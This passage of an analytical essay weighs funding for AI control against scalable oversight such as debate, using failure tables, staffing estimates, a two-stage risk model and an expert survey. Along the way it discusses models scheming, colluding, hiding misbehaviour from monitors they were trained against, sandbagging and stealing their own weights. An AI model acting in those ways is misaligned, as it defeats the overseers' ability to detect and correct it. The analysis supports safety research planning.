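| Developers are unwilling to pay for safety | Unclear, since nobody knows what debate training would cost | Vulnerable |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Models become deceptive early in training | Resistant, if the theory holds in practice | Resistant, since it assumes deception |
| AI systems collude | Vulnerable | Vulnerable where AI systems do the monitoring |
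| Training on a narrow task makes a model broadly misaligned | Vulnerable | Resistant, since it doesn't rely on good aims |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Vulnerable | Vulnerable where people must judge flagged work |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | Vulnerable | Resistant, since it doesn't rely on good aims |

By this count, control covers two of the five failures that debate is clearly vulnerable to, and is itself vulnerable to the other three. Those three probably become more likely as AI approaches superintelligence, so the combination is strongest for early systems, which is also where Redwood wants to use control. Dung and Mai instead pair debate with representation engineering, which detects and changes the patterns inside a network that correspond to traits such as honesty. They think the two together could prevent almost all of the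 failures they list. Somebody who wants to protect against debate's weaknesses might therefore fund interpretability as well as control, or instead of it.

When a company builds its debate judges and its monitors from the same models, scalable oversight and control share a weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were substantially more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they were more accurate, or if they shared a developer or basic architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. That would make AI overseers less independent as people rely on them more.

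These results concern honest mistakes on test questions, and two good models might choose the same wrong answer because it is the closest to the right one. The results therefore don't show that a monitor would miss the same sabotage as a debate judge, but they do make it risky to multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent. Using another developer's model as the monitor might help, though probably less as the leading models become more alike. Collusion is a separate danger, and the Hugging Face attack showed that agents from one company may help one another without being told to.

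Both agendas also benefit from readable reasoning, which is becoming harder to monitor. Control monitors rely on it, and Shah and colleagues expect explanations that people can follow to improve oversight. Debate may suffer less if reasoning becomes unreadable, because debaters still have to write arguments for the judge. Shah and Farquhar expect to rely next on control if their models' reasoning stops being readable. Control would then work only if monitors could judge a model by its actions and other evidence, and they note that developers could build such monitors more easily if reasoning stayed readable for longer.

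### Training against a monitor

A developer with a good monitor could penalise the model in training whenever the monitor flags bad behaviour. Scalable oversight depends on something like this, since it aims to improve training by improving people's judgement. But Shah and colleagues warn that developers may want to keep monitors out of training, because the model could learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

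Suppose a model misbehaves 1,000 times during tests and the monitor flags 800 of those cases. The developer then trains the model against the monitor until it flags nothing. The model may now behave well, or it may still misbehave 300 times in ways the monitor can't recognise. Either way the monitor flags nothing, so the developer can no longer use it to distinguish the two outcomes. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar in their maths experiment without a critic, where the judge's scores rose as the answers got worse.

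Shah and colleagues propose using different techniques for training a model and for checking the result. For example, a developer might examine a model's internal activity after training but not give the judge used in training access to the same tools. The drawback is that the developer trains with a weaker judge than it could have used. The separation can also erode gradually if the developer keeps retraining until a version passes the check, because this can select a deceptive model that the check misses, even though the developer never trained on the check. Suppose a hidden check fails to detect a deceptive model 5 per cent of the time. If the developer tests 20 versions, all of them deceptive, and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent.

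Two monitors with similar blind spots would offer less protection still, since a model trained to satisfy one might also get past the other.

A developer can't ignore what its monitor finds. In a low-stakes setting, the whole plan is to find errors and train them away. The developer could find and correct whatever in training encouraged the behaviour, without rewarding the model for avoiding detection. Shah and Farquhar say their team has a framework for deciding when developers can train on a model's written reasoning with little risk of making it less readable. The conflict may therefore depend partly on how much a developer trains on a monitor and in what way. But the best judge available is valuable both for training a model and for checking it, and using it heavily in training makes it less useful for checking.

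### Complementary work and unequal budgets

Even if the two agendas help each other, they may deserve very different amounts of funding. Nobody has measured how much usable safety research increases with effort on either agenda, but suppose that 1 per cent more effort on control always increased it by 0.6 per cent, and 1 per cent more on oversight increased it by 0.2 per cent. The best split would then be three to one in favour of control, even though spending nothing on oversight would leave no usable research at all. If the two figures were reversed, oversight should get three-quarters of the funding.

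Success with one agenda sometimes also reduces the need for the other. Control has less to stop when scalable oversight works well, and oversight matters less where control keeps a developer's most powerful AI away from work that is hard to check. Redwood argues that a schemer must defeat both alignment and control. This is a reason to have both, but it doesn't establish that control deserves "at least similar" investment. Redwood bases that claim on a separate judgement that control offers good returns.

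The split between the two agendas matters for the field as a whole rather than for each organisation. A foundation could give all of its money to debate, or all of it to control, if other funders already paid for enough of the rest. A developer has less freedom, because a well-funded debate project at a university won't restrict what the developer's own agents can access.

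## Where the next researcher or grant should go

Deciding where to add a researcher requires knowing roughly how many people already work on each agenda, because the tenth person on a problem usually adds more than the thousandth. Nobody publishes good counts, but the most useful estimates are in Arb Research's review of 2025. It measures effort in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people each working half-time on a subject count as one.

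### How many people work on each agenda

Arb Research estimates that control had 5 to 50 FTEs, weak-to-strong generalization had 2 to 20, and work on AI systems that supervise the improvement of other AI systems had 1 to 10. Arb's review gives no figure for debate. The nearest substitute is its estimate of 5 to 10 FTEs for "asymptotic guarantees", which means trying to prove that a safety process would work given enough data, training time and model capacity. The UK AI Security Institute funds that work, which includes the safety case based on debate.

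Together these three entries suggest 8 to 40 FTEs for scalable oversight. Control might therefore have had anywhere from an eighth as many people to six times as many. The geometric means of the two ranges are about 16 for control and 18 for scalable oversight, but the review doesn't show that these are the most likely values.

The categories make any ratio even less certain. The paper by Engels and colleagues on how oversight scales appears under both weak-to-strong generalization and AI supervision, so the same people's time may count twice. Shallow Review's *Make AI solve it* page lists six papers on debate, eight on AI supervision and four on weak-to-strong generalization, alongside seven on getting AI systems to explain themselves or each other, which only some people would call scalable oversight. Monitoring of models' written reasoning, which has its own entry with 10 to 100 FTEs,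 could also be counted as control. Including all of it would bring the total for control to 15 to 150 FTEs.

The estimates also predate the upheavals of 2026. Anthropic alone has since moved more than 100 people to safety work of all kinds, twice the top of the estimated range for control.

### The shares that control's advocates want

In 2024, Redwood Research asked for control to get at least similar investment to alignment, comparing the two as ways of reducing the risk from scheming models. But when Shlegeris suggested about 20 per cent for control in 2025, he meant a share of all safety research, including research on failures that involve no scheming.

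Control probably had less than 20 per cent in 2025. The low ends of Arb Research's estimates for other agendas add up to more than 550 FTEs, and that leaves out the 500 or more people who do ordinary post-training at AI companies. Even with 50 FTEs, control would have had about 8 per cent. Counting all monitoring of written reasoning as control, and taking the top of both ranges, raises the share to about a fifth. (The reviewers did not design these figures to be added together, and some people may appear under several headings.)

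The case for giving control a larger share was also easier to make in 2024, when Redwood Research knew of no research besides its own paper that explicitly demonstrated a control evaluation. By the end of 2025, there were test environments, several teams and a conference. Control may still deserve a larger share, but the next researcher will join a field where others have already done some of the easiest work.

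### A model with two stages

Wentworth objects that control leaves the later, harder problem unsolved. A simple model can show how much this should affect a budget. Apart from one set of figures from a reader of his essay, the arithmetic here is illustrative and doesn't come from anyone in the dispute.

Let p1 be the chance that the period of early transformative AI passes without a catastrophe, and p2 the chance that superintelligence then goes well. People survive only if both happen, so the chance of survival is p1 × p2. The risks in the two stages are R1 = 1 − p1 and R2 = 1 − p2.

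Progress is easier to compare in log-odds than in percentage points. If p1 is 90 per cent, the odds of success are 9 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 9. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.1, whatever they were before.

Suppose a small unit of work adds t to the log-odds of a stage with probability p. The probability then rises by about t × p × (1 − p). As a proportion of p, this is t × (1 − p), or t × R. Survival is a product, so it rises in the same proportion. If a unit of control work adds t1 in the first stage, and a unit of work on the later problem adds t2 in the second, control is the better use of effort when

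t1 × R1 > t2 × R2.

Improving a stage that will probably go well anyway gains little. If R1 is 10 per cent and R2 is 99 per cent, adding 0.1 to the log-odds of success at the first stage raises the chance of survival by about 1 per cent of its current value, while the same change at the second stage raises it by about 10 per cent.

The reader of Wentworth's essay used those same risks, which put the chance of survival at 0.9 per cent. He supposed that spending a billion dollars on control would cut R1 from 10 to 5 per cent, raising survival to 0.95 per cent, while spending the same sum on alignment would cut R2 from 99 to 98 per cent, raising survival to 1.8 per cent. Each billion would roughly double the odds of success in its stage, so he was treating the two kinds of work as about equally tractable. He still concluded that both deserved billions, because even control's gain of 0.05 percentage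 points in humanity's chance of survival is worth a great deal of money.

But on these figures, a funder who can pay for only one should choose alignment, because it adds 18 times as much. For smaller steps the advantage is about tenfold, so control would have to be about ten times as tractable to be the better choice. If R2 is only 30 per cent, control would have to be three times as tractable.

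Wentworth accepts a range of 2 to 20 per cent for the chance that early AI succeeds at scheming. The table uses that range for R1 and shows how tractable control has to be relative to work on the later stage.

| Risk in the first stage | Later risk of 10% | Later risk of 30% | Later risk of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

Measuring progress in log-odds is an assumption fairly favourable to control. If a unit of work instead removed a tenth of whichever risk it addressed, cutting R2 from 99 to about 89 per cent would multiply the chance of survival by about 11, while cutting R1 from 10 to 9 per cent would raise it by about 1 per cent.

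Redwood Research's claim about tractability covers only scheming models and an eight-year period, so we can't get the missing ratio from it. Someone could agree with the claim and still think a year of work on debate does more to address the risks of superintelligence than a year of work on control does to address those of early AI.

### When control also helps with the later stage

The model so far treats control as useless after the first stage, which its advocates would reject, since they want controlled AIs to help solve the later problem. Suppose a unit of control work also adds s to the log-odds of the second stage. Control is then the better choice when

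t1 × R1 + s × R2 > t2 × R2.

If the earlier risk is 10 per cent and the later risk is 99 per cent, control has to be about ten times as tractable as direct work on the later stage when it does nothing for that stage (s = 0). If control does half as much for the later stage as direct work does (s is half of t2), it has to be only five times as tractable. If it does 90 per cent as much, equal tractability is enough. If the later risk is 30 per cent instead, control has to be three times as tractable when s is zero, and one and a half times as tractable when s is half of t2.

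This term can matter more than anything control does in the first stage. If R1 is 10 per cent and R2 is 99 per cent, a unit of control that adds 0.1 in the first stage and 0.02 in the second gets about two-thirds of its value from the second. For someone who fears superintelligence most, the case for control therefore depends mainly on whether controlled AIs will do good alignment research.

There are other ways for s to be positive. One reader who discussed Wentworth's essay suggested that AIs between the early stage and superintelligence might produce convincing evidence that racing ahead is dangerous, and that people who believed it would act more cautiously. Control could help a little by letting researchers safely run more experiments during that period. The same reader thought this was a stronger argument for other kinds of research than for control.

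The term s could also be negative. If control makes companies complacent, or helps them improve their models faster than they can make them safe, it lowers the odds in the second stage. If s is minus half of t2, control would have to be about 15 times as tractable in the reader's example, and four and a half times as tractable with a later risk of 30 per cent. Nobody has measured s, and there is no agreement on its sign.

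Scalable oversight has a similar side effect, because better judgement of an AI's work helps people review the actions a monitor flags. But this matters less when the early risk is low. If a unit of oversight work adds half as much in the first stage as in the second, and the risks in the two stages are 10 and 30 per cent, the requirement for control rises only from 3 to 3.5.

### Substitutes in the first stage

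Within the first stage, alignment and control are substitutes, because scheming causes harm only if both fail. If the chance of scheming is 40 per cent and the chance that control then fails is 25 per cent, the risk is 10 per cent. Reducing control's chance of failure to 20 per cent would lower the risk by two percentage points. If alignment research had already halved the chance of scheming, the same improvement in control would lower the risk by only one point.

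By contrast, improving the odds in the first stage is worth more when the second stage is more likely to go well. Raising p1 from 90 to 95 per cent adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of survival if p2 is 1 per cent, but 3.5 points if p2 is 70 per cent. Control is therefore worth less when researchers get better at preventing scheming, and more when they get better at aligning superintelligence. A funder who is optimistic about using debate to align superintelligence has more reason to fund control than a pessimist does.

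Multiplying the two chances can also mislead if one affects the other. Alignment research may remove clumsy schemers first and leave those best at hiding, which are also the hardest to control. If halving the chance of scheming raised the chance that control fails from 25 to 40 per cent, the risk would fall from 10 to 8 per cent rather than to 5. Control research would then keep more of its value than if the two chances were independent.

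Redwood expects scalable oversight to reduce the chance of scheming only slightly, so it is a minor alternative to control in the first stage. The main alternatives there are interpretability, auditing and other work on models' motives. The case for choosing scalable oversight over control rests mostly on the second stage, or on failures such as slop that are unrelated to scheming.

### Diminishing returns and timing

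The model uses fixed values of t1 and t2, but these should fall as an agenda grows. Suppose each doubling of staff adds the same amount to the log-odds of an agenda's stage, whichever agenda it is. One more person then adds about twice as much to an agenda with 10 people as to one with 20.

On that assumption, the next control researcher could be anywhere from about a sixth to eight times as productive as the next oversight researcher, based on Arb Research's ranges. If the risks are 10 and 99 per cent, the control researcher would have to be ten times as productive to justify choosing control, so oversight is the better choice throughout the ranges, as long as control does nothing for the second stage. If the risks are 10 and 30 per cent, the required ratio is three, which falls within the ranges, so better staffing figures could decide the question.

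The same assumption can be used to judge the target shares. If all effort went to one stage or the other and the risks did not change much, the best split would be in proportion to R1 and R2. Control should then get about 9 per cent when the risks are 10 and 99 per cent, and 25 per cent when they are 10 and 30. In the first case, a 20 per cent share would be right only if doubling control staff did about 2.5 times as much as doubling staff on the later problem. In the second, it would be right even if doubling control staff did a quarter less than doubling staff on the later problem. So the 20 per cent figure is fairly easy to justify for someone who thinks superintelligence will probably go well, but hard to justify for someone as pessimistic as Wentworth's reader.

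An equal split between the two stages would require a ratio of ten in the first case and three in the second. Redwood's request that control receive investment similar to alignment doesn't require such high ratios, because it concerns the first stage. The risk there is the chance of scheming multiplied by the chance that control fails, so cutting either by 10 per cent is equally valuable.

Timing favours control in one respect, because developers need it before they run dangerous models, while work on superintelligence could continue afterwards with AI help. Suppose ten people study oversight for three years, and early transformative AI then makes them five times as productive for two more. They do 30 person-years of work before the change and the equivalent of 100 after it. An eleventh person who joined only for the first three years would add 3 person-years to the total of 130. The same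 person might make a much larger difference to whether control is ready in time.

But the 100 later years are worth that much only if people can tell good results from slop, so oversight research done beforehand could be far more valuable than its share of the total suggests. Some research also can't be hurried. Finding the errors in a proof about debate may take several people years, and if a funder waits for AI labour, there may be nobody left who knows the subject.

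### A survey of researchers' priorities

The model depends on how tractable each agenda is. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers about something close to tractability. They invited 515 people to rate any of 105 technical research areas they knew well, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated research areas from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance rating measured how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion of damage. The tractability rating measured how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings, leaving out 29 areas that had too few ratings.

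| Area | Importance | Tractability | People rating it | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 | 4 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 | 15 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 | 32 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 | 44 |
| Iterated amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 | 47 |
| Preventing a model from stealing its own weights | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 | 58 |
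| Recursive reward modelling | 3.22 | 3.13 | 8–9 | 63 |

(Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are scalable oversight methods in which people use earlier AI systems to help them train or judge later ones.)

Respondents considered control and debate about equally important, and control more tractable. This independently supports the view that control offers quicker results, but the support is weak because only four people rated control. If one of them had given a tractability rating three points lower, control would have ranked below debate. Different people also rated different areas, so part of the gap may come from differences in how strictly they rated.

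The ratings also can't go straight into the model. An area rated 4.25 for tractability could be 2 or 20 times as tractable as one rated 3.5, rather than the 1.2 times you get by dividing the scores. An accident that killed 101 people would meet the survey's threshold for severe harm, so an area could be rated important without making much difference to whether humanity survives. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that asking for progress within two years disadvantages slower research. That probably includes work on the theory of debate.

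The differences between areas of control research are more useful to a funder. Monitoring agents ranked near the top, while restricting access and preventing the theft of weights were rated important but hard to advance with $10 million. The survey recommends funding independent evaluations, scalable oversight tools and test environments for groups of agents in the short term, and leaving security to larger programmes lasting two to five years. A small grant may therefore be enough to make progress on a better monitor but not on secure infrastructure.

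Research on detecting hidden abilities would help both agendas, since a model that deliberately underperforms can undermine either one. This area ranked sixth and received 16 ratings, more than any other, and respondents agreed about it unusually closely. Some suggested building models with hidden abilities to test whether other people can find them. One concern was that researchers may find only the abilities they already suspect.

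### Who does the work and who would pay anyway

When researchers choose between agendas, their own skills may matter more than each agenda's average value. Someone trained in complexity theory might be ten times as useful on proofs about debate as on software for monitoring agents, and that difference alone could outweigh any of the ratios in the middle row of the table of risks. Funders face a similar constraint because they can choose only among the people who apply, and a strong proposal in the second-best area will often be better than a weak one in the best area.

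Outside researchers are also limited because they mostly lack access to unreleased models. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to frontier models. Without it, an outside researcher's control work affects safety only if a developer adopts the result, while a researcher at the company can change the safeguards directly.

A grant is also worth less if a developer would have paid for the work itself. Suppose a charity funds a control tool that companies would otherwise have built a year later, and the tool matters for three years. The grant adds only one of those three years of protection. If control addresses a 10 per cent risk and scalable oversight a 30 per cent risk, control would then have to look nine times as tractable, rather than three times, to be the better choice.

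After the break-ins of 2026, developers have strong reasons of their own to improve sandboxes, logs and access restrictions, which also protect them from thieves and embarrassing accidents. They have less reason to pay someone to show that their newest model could defeat those safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers may have an incentive to understate what their models can do when they must meet regulatory standards. Grants for independent red teams and evaluators are therefore less likely than grants for ordinary security to replace money that companies would have spent anyway.

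Another option is to fund efforts to get companies to use existing methods. Redwood Research suggests that people outside the companies consider pressing them to commit to control. A company could promise to run high-quality control evaluations or to let an outside evaluator run them. Redwood thinks it would be easier to agree on standards of evidence for these evaluations than for other approaches.

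Companies have commercial reasons to fund some scalable oversight as well, because a model that people can train on difficult work is a better product. Those reasons are strongest for methods that raise performance on code or science within a year or two, and much weaker for proofs about debaters far more capable than their judge or tests of whether an oversight method survives collusion. The UK government's Alignment Project may fund some of the work that companies have less reason to support.

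The model also leaves out every outcome except survival. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one critic worried that making large numbers of misaligned AIs work under surveillance could be a moral horror. Shlegeris was very sympathetic to this concern, but he did not think the techniques that interest him are objectionable unless it is wrong to frustrate an AI's wish to take over. Someone who gives weight to the possible interests of AI systems may want a larger expected benefit from control before funding it.

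### Plans for different amounts of time

The right split also depends on how much time developers will have to use the research. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes scenarios that differ in how much political will there is to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Political support | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
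| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company cares | Limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Almost none |

Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E. He concludes that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better. In both, people soon hand much of the safety work to AI systems. Under Plan C, this handover may be hurried and "janky". Under Plan D, the small team would concentrate on getting research out of its AIs and preparing a plausibly safe handover.

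Plans C and D favour work that is ready to use. A team with a few months and little computing power can install a monitor that already exists, but it can't wait for somebody to finish the theory of debate. This doesn't give everything to control, since the team also has to decide whether the AI's research is good and whether the AI is fit to take over. Practical oversight methods, such as ways for a few tired people to find the errors in a long AI-written paper, would be worth a lot to it. (For comparison, the delay that Anthropic announced in 2026 was at least six weeks, a little short of the two months at the bottom of Plan C's range.)

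If the field has ten years, slower research becomes more worthwhile. Some people go further than Plan A and want governments to be able to halt frontier development worldwide until the field can justify continuing, which might take decades of research. With a halt that long, much of today's control work would be out of date before anyone needed it, while a correct theorem about debate would still hold.

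Greenblatt's estimates also suggest a use for money outside both agendas. By those estimates, moving the world from Plan E to Plan A would cut the risk by 68 percentage points. Few technical projects could reduce it by a similar amount, so even a grant with a small chance of increasing political will might be as worthwhile as one for control or debate. In Plan E, where almost no one is working on safety, Greenblatt focuses on increasing political will.

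Anthropic's alignment science blog describes another plan that developers could follow on a short timetable. They would audit a model in several ways during training, using interpretability and unusual prompts. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would quickly look for a rough cause, rewind the later part of training and try again. They would repeat this until the model appeared aligned or kept failing in the same ways, in which case they would have to change plans. A new researcher could therefore work on a third option, auditing, which is strictly neither control nor scalable oversight. The plan's weakness is that repeated attempts can eventually produce a model that passes the audits without being aligned.

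*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues for combining actions that depend on different conditions, so that a plan can still work if some of them are false. If three independent conditions each have a 60 per cent chance of being true, a plan that needs all of them works about 22 per cent of the time, and a plan that needs only one works about 94 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to fund control alongside alignment in the first stage, where either can prevent a schemer from causing a catastrophe. The argument does not apply to choosing between the two stages, because people have to get through both. A funder who diversified only within the first stage would still be relying on somebody else to solve the later problem.
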